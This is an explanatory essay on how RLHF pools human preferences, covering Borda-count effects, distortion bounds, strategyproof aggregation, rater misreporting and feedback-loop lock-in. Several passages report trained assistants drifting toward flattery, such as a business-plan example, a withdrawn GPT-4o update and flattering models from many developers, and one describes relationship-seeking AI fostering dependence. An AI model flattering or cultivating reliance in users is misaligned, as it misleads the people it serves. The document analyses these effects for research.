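Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when a developer pools comparisons from people with different preferences and fits one score to each answer, the scores rank the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

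Suppose people compare three replies to a question about a business plan: a candid one, a flattering one and a refusal to comment. Sixty percent of users rank the candid reply first, the flattering one second and the refusal last. The other 40% rank the flattering reply first, the refusal second and the candid one last, because they would rather hear nothing than criticism.

| | Against candid | Against flattering | Against refusal | Average win rate |
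|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Flattering | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The flattering reply gets the highest score, even though most people rank the candid reply first and it would beat either alternative in a head-to-head vote. Without the refusal as an option, the candid reply would win 60 to 40.

This changes the assistant's behavior a lot. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put flattering about 0.31 points above candid, which implies that 42% of people prefer candid, when the true share is 60%. With β at 0.1, as before, an assistant that initially wrote all three replies equally often would end up flattering people about 95% of the time. If users had compared only the candid and flattering replies, it would choose candid over flattering 98% of the time. The refusal has this effect even though the trained assistant almost never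 refuses.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the result. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the order of the scores must match the order of the averages. In the example, no set of scores can reproduce all three pairwise results, and the best fit matches the averages but none of the pairwise results.

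The theorem holds if the developer has unlimited comparisons, every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, and training can give each answer any score. Real reward models don't meet these conditions, partly because a neural network's weights tie the scores of similar answers together. Even so, in a small experiment with artificial data, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

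Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem also covers answers that appear at different frequencies, weighting each opponent by how often it appears. If the candid and flattering replies are equally common, the flattering one wins only when refusals make up more than a fifth of the candidates. A developer who shows raters many refusals could therefore get a more flattering assistant by accident. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem, because a language model may word the same refusal in many ways, and each wording counts as a separate opponent.

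The result also depends on what the developer does with the votes before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace the individual votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. This leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The candid reply wins both its contests, so it ranks first. But the developer needs several votes on the same pair to find a majority. Paid annotators can supply them, while users of a live product mostly react to answers that nobody else has seen.

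It isn't obvious that the candid reply should win. Borda count rewards broadly acceptable answers, and no user ranks the flattering reply last, while 40% rank the candid one last. Supporters of the rule see this as a sensible compromise. The usual objection is that it favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### When exaggeration pays

The users who prefer candour can improve the candid reply's chances by falsely claiming to like the refusal better than the flattering reply. If a share x of all users do this, the flattering reply's average win rate falls from 0.7 to 0.7 − x/2, while the candid reply's stays at 0.6. The candid reply wins once x is above 20%, which is a third of the majority who prefer candour. The minority can't counter this by lying too, because its honest ranking already puts the flattering reply first and the candid one last.

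Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who rate answers therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In this example, though, one person lying achieves very little. With a million users, more than 200,000 would have to lie about the same comparison to change the winner. They would also have to know which comparison to lie about, which depends on how everyone else has voted. Users who want to exaggerate face their own collective action problem, unless they organise openly.

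Exaggeration can also backfire when several groups try it. Suppose half the users rank the candid reply first, half rank the flattering reply first, and everyone ranks the refusal last. If they all answer honestly, the candid and flattering replies each have an average win rate of 75%, and the refusal has 0%. Either group could make its favourite win by pretending to prefer the refusal to the other group's favourite, if the other group stays honest. If both groups pretend, all three replies average 50%, and training no longer discourages the refusals that everyone wanted least.

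### Strong preferences and small groups

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much they care. Suppose again that 60% of users prefer candour and 40% prefer flattery, and that each reply gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1. If the majority gets 1 from candour and 0.9 from flattery, while the minority gets 0 from candour and 1 from flattery, then flattery is better on average, by 0.94 to 0.6. If instead the majority gets only 0.2 from flattery and the minority gets 0.8 from candour, candour is better, by 0.92 to 0.52. The rankings can be the same in both cases, so the Borda winner is also the same, even though it is a good choice in only one of them.

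Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention it less, which slightly helps most users but seriously harms students who need the money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of users have high incomes and each loses one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains ten. Mentioning the grant would raise the average benefit by 1.2 units, but four out of five users would vote against it.

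Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from pooled comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings could do so in principle, if everyone used the scale honestly and in the same way. Even then, the researchers add, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Pooled comparisons do give the right order in some cases, notably when people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer, but they can go wrong when some answers divide people much more than others.

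A developer can at least look for such answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. In one version of the model, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores for the mixed data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The lower figure for the mixed data showed that it contained a hidden disagreement.

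The researchers then used the predicted ranges to make the reward model more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving. When the researchers ranked answers by the bottom end of their ranges instead, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. But this method favours answers that offend the fewest people. In the business plan example, it would probably make the assistant even more flattering, because so many users ranked the candid reply last.

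### How much does pooling cost on average?

Researchers disagree about how serious these losses are. They measure the losses by distortion, a term from voting theory. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines it as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any permitted model could give users to the average benefit they get from the model a training method produces. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, while a distortion of 5 means users could, in the worst case, have had five times the average benefit.

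In their model, people choose with some randomness, and λ (lambda) describes how reliably they pick the answer that benefits them more. If one answer gives a person a benefit of 1 and another gives 0, they choose the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−λ), or 99.3% when λ is 5. If the benefits differ by only 0.01, they choose the better one 51% of the time with the same λ. This randomness is useful because votes become more lopsided as preferences get stronger. Without it, Borda count can have infinite distortion.

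But a user's choices can only get so lopsided, since nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. Suppose λ is 5 and 2.5% of users get a benefit of 1 from one answer and nothing from the alternatives. The remaining users get 0.01 from each alternative and nothing from that answer. The two groups' choices then cancel out, and every comparison splits 50–50. Averaged over all users, the minority's answer provides about 2.5 times the benefit of any alternative, but if each user supplies only one comparison, the data look like coin flips and no method can identify that answer.

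Gölz and colleagues show that, in this situation, every method has a distortion of at least

(λ/2) · (1 + e^−λ) / (1 − e^−λ)

This minimum is about 2.5 when λ is 5 and about 5 when λ is 10. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves it exactly. The method looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of head-to-head comparisons, instead of giving each answer a score. In the business plan example, it would always choose the candid reply, which beats both of the others, if nothing limited how far training could move the model.

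Standard RLHF does worse in this analysis, and much worse if training has to keep the assistant close to its starting point, as it usually does. For example, suppose λ is 10 and there are three answers, A, B and C. One user in 4,000 gets a benefit of 1 from B and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 1 from C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. C appears in the comparison data about 22,000 times as often as A or B, so the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how they do against C. Both nearly always lose to C, but B wins slightly more often than A because its few supporters reliably choose it, so B gets the higher score.

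This does harm only if the assistant can't learn to write C. Suppose it originally wrote A and B about equally often and C almost never, and the limit on training keeps it from writing C much more often. Between A and B, it then picks B because B has the higher score, even though A would have been worth 400 times as much to the average user. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the loss can grow exponentially with λ.

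*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The newer one traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model wrote before RLHF. It also studies a version of RLHF that clips the rewards so that extreme scores count for less.

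In the table, M is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio, in either direction, between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the original model writes it. The entries hold for large λ, and "order of" means the bound leaves out constant factors and, for λM, some slowly growing ones.

| Method | No limit on how far training moves the model | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, with one comparison per user | about λ/2 | about λ/2 |
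| Nash learning | about λ/2 | about λ/2 |
| RLHF (Gölz and colleagues) | between about λ and λ²/4 | can grow exponentially with λ |
| RLHF with clipped rewards (Oko and colleagues) | – | order of λM in a representative case |
| The same, with no mismatch | – | order of λ |

The two papers are consistent. Gölz and colleagues said that their exponential example relied on a mismatch, and left open what happens without one. Oko and colleagues answer that question, and their bound for the mismatched case is fairly mild because it uses the logarithm of the mismatch, M. A hundredfold mismatch makes M about 4.6, and a ten-thousandfold mismatch only doubles it. In the example with A, B and C, the original model writes A and B about 11,000 times as often as they appear in the comparisons, so M is at least 9.3.

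A plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* says that, without a mismatch, RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. The abstract supports only the narrower claim that RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can offer. That guarantee is weak, since even the best method can leave users with a fifth of the benefit they could have had when λ is 10.

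These are worst cases, and an ordinary assistant may lose far less. The loss depends on how reliably its users choose and where its comparisons come from. Cursor keeps the mismatch small by training only on reactions to the current version, though it uses acceptances and rejections instead of comparisons. The mismatch could be large for a developer who reuses old comparisons between other models' answers.

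The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena's rankings. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked chatbot could be far less useful on average than another on the list. If the site selects pairs of chatbots in certain ways, the gap can be arbitrarily large. They find this concerning because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

Low distortion also doesn't protect minorities, since distortion measures only the average. A method could score well and still serve a small group badly if the group's losses barely affect that average.

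### Rules that make lying pointless

An aggregation rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods designed for diverse raters are not strategyproof. A small example from the paper can be restated in terms of candour and warmth. Suppose Ann values only candour and Ben values only warmth. One answer contains half a unit of each, so it is worth 0.5 to each of them. Another contains three quarters of a unit of candour and no warmth, so it is worth 0.75 to Ann and nothing to Ben.

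A developer who estimates each person's values and adds them up will choose the mixed answer, with a total of 1 against 0.75. Now suppose Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes candour. The mixed answer then seems worthless to her, its total drops to 0.5, and the candid answer wins. Ann gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make one such method's result almost arbitrarily bad, however many honest raters there are.

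Their remedy, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, replaces the sum with a median. The developer finds each rater's maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the set of values that best explains that rater's choices. These values measure how much the rater cares about each feature of an answer, such as warmth or length. The developer then takes the median for each feature. If five people value warmth at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and the median are both 3. If the person who values it at 5 claims to value it at 50, the mean rises to 12 but the median is still 3. The method is called pessimistic because of how it allows for errors in the estimates. The developer considers all the values consistent with each rater's data and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable of them.

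The method needs strong assumptions. Each person's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, and the developer must be able to adjust every feature independently of the others. Each rater's comparisons must also cover the whole range of ways the model might behave. Under these conditions, a rater can gain only a little by lying, and less with every comparison they supply. If there are k raters, d features and n comparisons from each rater, the loss in average benefit is at most of the order of

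√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The formula leaves out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possibilities. With 1,000 raters and 10 features, the first term is 0.1. Reducing the second term to 0.1 as well would take about a billion comparisons from each rater. This is only an upper limit, so the method may work with far fewer. Even so, it doesn't suit a product whose typical user never rates anything, and would be easier to use with a small panel of paid annotators.

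Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, without extra assumptions, a strategyproof method with k raters can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. Their argument applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, according to which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

The median method avoids this limit partly because its analysis assumes that the median of people's values is close to the mean. That assumption is doubtful when a minority cares much more than everyone else, and a rule that ignores exaggerated preferences will also ignore some strong, sincere ones. In the Pell Grant example, the median user loses one unit from hearing about the grant, but the average user gains 1.2.

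### Rewarding accuracy and charging for influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider raters who give feedback repeatedly, for example every week. They worry about the sort of user who gives a response 0 or 10 out of 10 to pull the average towards their real opinion. In their scheme, each rater states the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer releases the model, learns from customers' experience which answer was actually better, and updates the rater's weight:

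new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The number α controls how quickly inaccurate raters lose influence. Suppose a rater believes there is a 70% chance that the first answer is better. Their expected squared error is 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.3 if they exaggerate and report 100%. Honest reporting is therefore the best way for a rater to keep their influence.

Hao and Duan compare the developer's total error with that of the most accurate single rater. Over T rounds, the excess error grows in proportion to T if the developer takes a plain average, but only in proportion to √T if it adjusts the raters' weights. With adjusted weights, the average excess per round is therefore about a tenth as large after 100 times as many rounds. Hao and Duan's simulations support this, but the raters' preferences and the correct answers were both randomly generated.

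Hao and Duan also find that the median does not encourage honesty, contrary to Kleine Buening and colleagues. The two results rest on different assumptions about what raters want. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' paper, raters want a model that suits them, so they gain little by distorting the median. In Hao and Duan's paper, each rater wants the developer to use their own report, so they all try to guess what the middle report will be. A user who dislikes flattery seems closer to the first kind of rater, and a contractor who wants to stay influential may be closer to the second.

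The larger problem is that adjusted weights require a correct answer. One exists when people judge whether a summary left out an important fact. But when users want different things, "accurate" means good at predicting what customers will like, so a rater who speaks for a minority would steadily lose influence by being honest. And if the developer measures customers' experience by their thumbs-up clicks, the scheme will reward raters for predicting the bias in those clicks.

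Payments are another option. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several proposals that build on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which participants pay for the losses their reports impose on everyone else. Ann's lie made Ben 0.5 worse off, so she would have to pay 0.5 for a gain of 0.25 and would be better off telling the truth. However, the developer would have to express everyone's benefits in money and collect payments from people who are already helping it by rating answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and Hao and Duan point to the complicated billing.

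### Voting without exaggeration

The simplest way to stop people from overstating their preferences is to ignore how strong those preferences are. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, August 2026) studies two kinds of rule that do this when the model has to choose between two options. Under voting by issues, people vote on each choice separately, and more votes for an option can never make the model less likely to pick it. Under random dictatorship, the model picks a person at random for each choice and does what that person would want. If 60% of users want candour and 40% want flattery, it is candid 60% of the time. Both kinds of rule are strategyproof, assuming again that preferences are weighted sums of known features.

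Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary pooled RLHF can be strategyproof too, if raters always choose the option they prefer and the choices in training match those the model will face in use. RLHF then becomes a form of voting by issues. The business plan example, where lying about the refusal helped the candid reply, differs from the setting they analyse. In their analysis, the model chooses between two options at rates that reflect the votes. Reinforcement learning usually goes further and pushes the assistant towards whichever answer has the highest score. When many answers could score highest, a false vote against one can help another.

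Random dictatorship also protects people with strong preferences poorly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion has no limit. The worst case arises when a few people care a great deal about something and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite, as in the Pell Grant problem. The researchers didn't find this pattern when they tested their rules on real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the losses were limited.

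Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data and calculated how much each would benefit under different rules. Under RLHF, random dictatorship and a rule that maximises the average benefit, some people were worse off than if the model had chosen between the answers at random. The researchers prevented this by setting a minimum benefit that everyone had to receive, which amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This reduced the average benefit, and most of the reduction came from accommodating a small number of people.

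Wojtowicz and colleagues say that misreporting is currently "not a major issue for chatbots", but expect it to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions. They offer no measurements. Their view of the present is plausible for common questions, where a single user has almost no influence and most people won't even take the time to give an honest rating. It is less convincing for obscure subjects, where Hillel and colleagues' simulated user could change a model with a few hundred ratings.

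### Which remedies need to know who is rating

Some of these methods work with anonymous votes, but others require the developer to know which ratings came from the same person.

| Method | Does the developer need to identify each rater? |
|---|---|
| Majority labels (Copeland) | No, but it needs several votes on the same pair |
| Nash learning | No |
| Predicting a range of scores | No |
| Pessimistic median | Yes, with many comparisons from each rater |
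| Adjusted weights | Yes, over many rounds |
| Payments | Yes |
| Voting by issues | Not across questions |
| Random dictatorship | Only if different people rate different questions |
| Minimum benefit for everyone | Yes |

The methods that work with anonymous votes don't generally make people report their preferences honestly. Voting by issues is the exception, but it discards any information about how much people care. Nash learning and majority labels deal with disagreement, while a range of scores only reveals it.

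A developer can't estimate a rater's values or track their accuracy without some label that connects that person's ratings. A consistent pseudonym would do, but even that conflicts with some privacy measures, such as Anthropic's removal of the link between feedback and the user's identity.

A strategyproof rule also does not stop anyone from voting more than once. A person with ten accounts has ten chances of being picked in a random dictatorship, and can shift a median that a single exaggerated report would not move. Even an anonymous vote therefore needs some way to check that each person votes only once.

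## How does a shared habit of the model become fixed?

The people who rate next year's model will have spent this year using the current one, which may have changed what they like. A habit such as opening answers with a compliment could sustain itself this way, because users who have come to expect compliments mark down answers without them. Voting rules don't account for this effect, since they take people's preferences as given.

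A shared habit can become fixed through a feedback loop. Users' ratings change the model, which changes what users see. This changes what they want, and therefore how they rate the model next. If the loop is strong enough, it can end in lock-in, where early choices have made one outcome hard to leave even if another would be better.

### Drawing balls from an urn

The simplest model of such a loop is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Red could stand for complimentary answers and blue for plain ones. Users see each style as often as the model writes it and approve of whatever they see. Each approval adds another example of that style to the training data.

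The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. Two blue draws are equally likely, and so is one of each. This pattern continues, so after n draws, every possible number of red draws from 0 to n has the same chance:

1 / (n + 1)

In the long run, red is therefore as likely to end up with under 10% of the balls as with 45% to 55%. The share hardly moves later on, because adding one ball to a thousand changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Early draws matter far more. If the first ball is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. Nothing special about red balls explains why an urn ends up 80% red, although someone who found that urn might look for such an explanation.

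In Pólya's urn, each drawn ball is returned with another of the same colour, and both colours keep being drawn. With stronger reinforcement, one colour can take over. Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one blue, and the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. If red is drawn first, the chance of drawing it again is 4/5 instead of 2/3. Eventually every draw gives the same colour, and in 54% of runs this happens from the first draw.

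The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that one option can take over even when people's tastes differ. Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A buyer gains 10 units by choosing their favourite, and either technology gives one more unit for each person who has already bought it. At first, everyone buys their favourite. But once A leads by more than 10 buyers, people who prefer B choose A too, and B never sells again. Chance decides which technology gets that far ahead, and it takes about 120 buyers on average.

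In Arthur's model, buyers benefit directly when others make the same choice, as telephone users do when more people join the network. Users of an assistant gain nothing from other people's compliments, so any reinforcement has to come from habit and from how the developer trains the model.

### Songs, comments and names

Nobody can rerun a real market to find out whether a hit was lucky, so Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several versions of a music market at once for their *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world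 had downloaded each song. All the download counts started at zero.

The same songs did better in some worlds than in others. The best songs, judged by their popularity among people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Popular songs also led by more in all eight worlds than they did without the counts. When the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

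Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor found a similar effect from a single early vote. In a five-month experiment on a news site that resembled Reddit, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an artificial vote up or down. According to MIT News, an early positive vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate the comment favourably and raised the comment's average rating by 25%. An early negative vote had no lasting effect overall, because some readers joined in but others corrected it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the votes seem to have changed readers' opinions, with little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. The herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT or general news.

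Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, studied how a settled convention can change. Their 194 participants, in ten online groups, repeatedly met in pairs and tried to give the same name to a person in a photograph. They earned money when their answers matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added a minority who always used a different one. The old name survived when this minority was less than about a quarter of the group, but when it reached a quarter, most of the others soon switched.

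Neither the 32% figure nor the one-quarter figure applies to feedback buttons, because people who use an assistant don't see each other's ratings and earn nothing by agreeing. Other users' opinions reach them only through the model's behaviour.

### When crowds correct themselves

Social influence doesn't always lead to lock-in. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that crowds usually recover from a bad start. In one example, only 15% of people would naturally choose option A, but 95% of early choosers happen to pick it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and A's popularity, 55% of them choose A. That lowers A's popularity, so fewer people in later groups choose it, and the better option eventually overtakes it.

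A can lock in only if, at some point, its popularity leads the next people to choose it at a rate at least equal to its current share. Pólya's urn is on this boundary, because the chance of drawing red always equals red's current share.

Van de Rijt reanalysed six experimental studies in which people faced a popular but inferior option, and found that the better option was recovering in all of them. In Solomon Asch's experiments, for example, people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with it 37% of the time when the others were unanimous, but only 9% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. In the music experiments reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity rankings and found that most of the false rankings came true. But van de Rijt shows that the mismatches between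 quality and popularity were shrinking, and still seemed to be shrinking when the trials ended. He also ran a longer experiment, in which the better option came to dominate in every trial.

However, recovery can take a very long time. If people give equal weight to their own taste and to the popularity of all past choices, the total number of choices must grow about fourfold to halve the error. If they give popularity a weight of 90%, it must grow about a thousandfold.

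Van de Rijt's argument also assumes that people can still easily find the less popular option. A shared assistant may hardly ever offer it, because training can turn a modest majority among raters into near uniformity in the answers. Suppose 40% of users naturally prefer an opening compliment and 60% prefer a plain answer, but habit also affects them, so the share who prefer compliments is

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × (share of answers that have compliments)

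When all answers are plain, 24% of users prefer compliments, and this rises to 64% when all answers have compliments. Suppose also that the developer trains each version from a model that writes both styles equally often, with β at 0.1, as before. A 64% majority then produces an assistant that compliments people 99.7% of the time, and a 24% minority produces one that almost never does. Either habit therefore sustains itself. The assistant settles into giving compliments if they start out in more than about 70% of answers, and into plain answers if they start out in fewer.

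If the assistant matched the users' preferences, compliments would always return to 40% of answers. If β were 0.5, they would settle at about 16%, wherever they started. Lock-in in this example requires both a moderate amount of habit and training that greatly exaggerates majorities.

### Retraining on what people pick

Much of the theory about AI concerns image generators, where the feedback loop is easy to see. Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged images, and other developers can train on them.

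In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each new model learns only from outputs that users picked from the previous one. They assumed that people choose according to an extended Bradley–Terry model. If users pick from a large number of candidates, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as RLHF with β equal to 1/t. Ten rounds therefore match a β of 0.1, the value in the example about compliments. This happens even if nobody builds a reward model or tries to maximise anything. The process is slower when users pick from only a few candidates, as on Midjourney.

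Their proof also shows that the average reward rises until only outputs with the highest reward remain. The researchers illustrated this with a generator of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and aeroplanes. When an automated judge favoured aeroplanes, they came to dominate the output within ten rounds. When it favoured the pictures a classifier was most confident about, regardless of class, the mix of classes still became more and more uneven, because classifiers are more confident about some subjects than others. When two thirds of the pictures in each round were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose for a while.

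In that work, users' tastes stay the same. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added the model's effect on those tastes, which move part of the way towards the new model's average output after each round. The researchers prove that if the model trains only on users' picks, an option with a large enough head start, both in the output and in people's tastes, will take over completely.

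In an experiment with simulated users, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the pictures to over 95% in 20 rounds when the users began by wanting aeroplanes, and cats took over when they began by wanting cats. But the users' tastes shifted by only 1% in each round, so their original tastes still had a weight of 82% after 20 rounds, and they mostly got what they had already wanted. The experiment therefore confirms that repeated selection narrows a model, but is weak evidence that a model can change its users' tastes.

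Wei and colleagues also prove that enough outside data leads to the same final mix from any starting point. With the settings of their experiment, the proof requires users' picks to make up less than a ten-billionth of the training data, a limit too strict to be useful in practice. In the experiments, users' picks could make up a much larger share. With 90% real photographs, the classes stayed nearly equal from either start. With one third real photographs, chosen to favour four rarer classes, each of those classes still made up more than 8% of the output after 20 rounds. Answers written by people could play a similar role in an assistant's training, though nobody knows how many it would take.

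### When the developer picks first

Developers also choose which outputs to train on. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues model this as a loop. The developer selects training examples, the public decides which of the new model's outputs to keep and share, and those outputs join the next round's training data.

If the developer and the public have the same favourite outputs, the model soon produces nothing else. If their favourites only partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If they have no favourites in common, the developer determines which outputs survive, and the public can only choose among those. For example, if the developer wanted plain answers and the public wanted flattery, users would end up with the most flattering of the plain answers.

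Falahati and colleagues prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can at once preserve what only one side likes, give both sides equal influence, and make the outcome independent of the starting point. They assume that tastes are fixed and that the model trains almost entirely on its own selected output.

They also tested the idea with GPT-2, an early language model, by giving the two sides different preferences about sentence length. Sentences settled at about four words, but it is unclear whether this shows the developer's advantage. The main text gives the developer's preferred range as one to three words, while a figure caption gives it as three to four, and the result fits the prediction only if the caption is right.

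Loss of diversity may also be avoidable without outside data. According to another theoretical result, in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), selecting outputs by several reward functions can, under certain conditions, lead to a stable mix that keeps some of what each one favors.

### Can beliefs lock in too?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to beliefs. In its mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy evidence and from an AI that pools everyone's beliefs. They treat the AI as an independent source, although its opinion already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

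If λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI, and the group consists of the AI and N − 1 users, it settles permanently on a false belief when

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1. The threshold would be far lower with a billion users, but the AI would presumably give each person less weight in a larger crowd. If it gives each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), the formula reduces to λ₂ > 1, and lock-in occurs only if people trust the AI more than themselves.

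Qiu and colleagues then ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played members of the public. Each held an opinion on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert authority, which combined their opinions and announced the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and given them no new evidence, which made lock-in more likely.

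Their analysis of real conversations is harder to interpret. It covered 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year, on a site that gives access to ChatGPT's models. The researchers measured the variety of ideas in users' own messages, mainly ideas about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

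Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. For instance, a new version might be better at certain tasks and so attract more conversations about them. The data also don't include users' ratings, so they can't show that narrower feedback led to a narrower model.

### Which links researchers have observed

No published study seems to have followed the whole loop in a deployed assistant, but there is evidence for most of its links.

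| Link | Evidence from AI assistants |
|---|---|
| Ratings change the model | Measured in products, including Meta's chatbot and Cursor |
| The model changes what users see | Measured in Meta's chatbot, which said goodbye more often |
| What users see changes what they want | Some experiments, with mixed results |
| Changed wants alter ratings and the next model | Only modelled or simulated |

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human to share them with in future. They made that choice straight after the conversation, so the effect may not last. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that using an AI that seeks a relationship can create demand for more AI companionship and lead people to see the AI as a friend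 instead of a tool. It adds that developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, when such an AI is most appealing. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to the model and told it more about themselves over repeated sessions, but the study can't show whether one caused the other.

There is also evidence that preferences are stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up in 2025 with people who had described in 2023 how they wanted an AI to behave. The share using AI daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92% agreed that their old description still fitted. This counts against the idea that using AI quickly changes what people want from it. But it is easy to agree with one's own earlier statement, and someone who still wants a "friendly and honest" assistant may have changed their mind about how friendly it should be.

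Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers run randomised experiments, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers. The experimenters could give some users plain answers and others complimentary ones for several months, then ask both groups to rate the same pairs of answers. If the groups' ratings differed, the experimenters could train a separate model on each group's ratings and see whether the models diverged further.

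### Resets, rivals and changing tastes

A developer can break the loop by replacing the model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT‑4o update in about a day. That update was easy to reverse because its effects were sudden and began on an obvious date. When a habit grows over several versions, it is less clear which version to restore. A reset also doesn't immediately change what users expect, so their ratings may push the restored model in the same direction again. Some habits can also grow without ratings, as emoji use did in Meta's character chatbot.

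Competition helps if people can compare assistants with different habits. But developers that train on similar user reactions may end up with similar models. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found that models from seven developers generally tended to flatter. Personalisation doesn't necessarily help. Qiu and colleagues argue that it would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, since a single user and a single AI can also reinforce each other.

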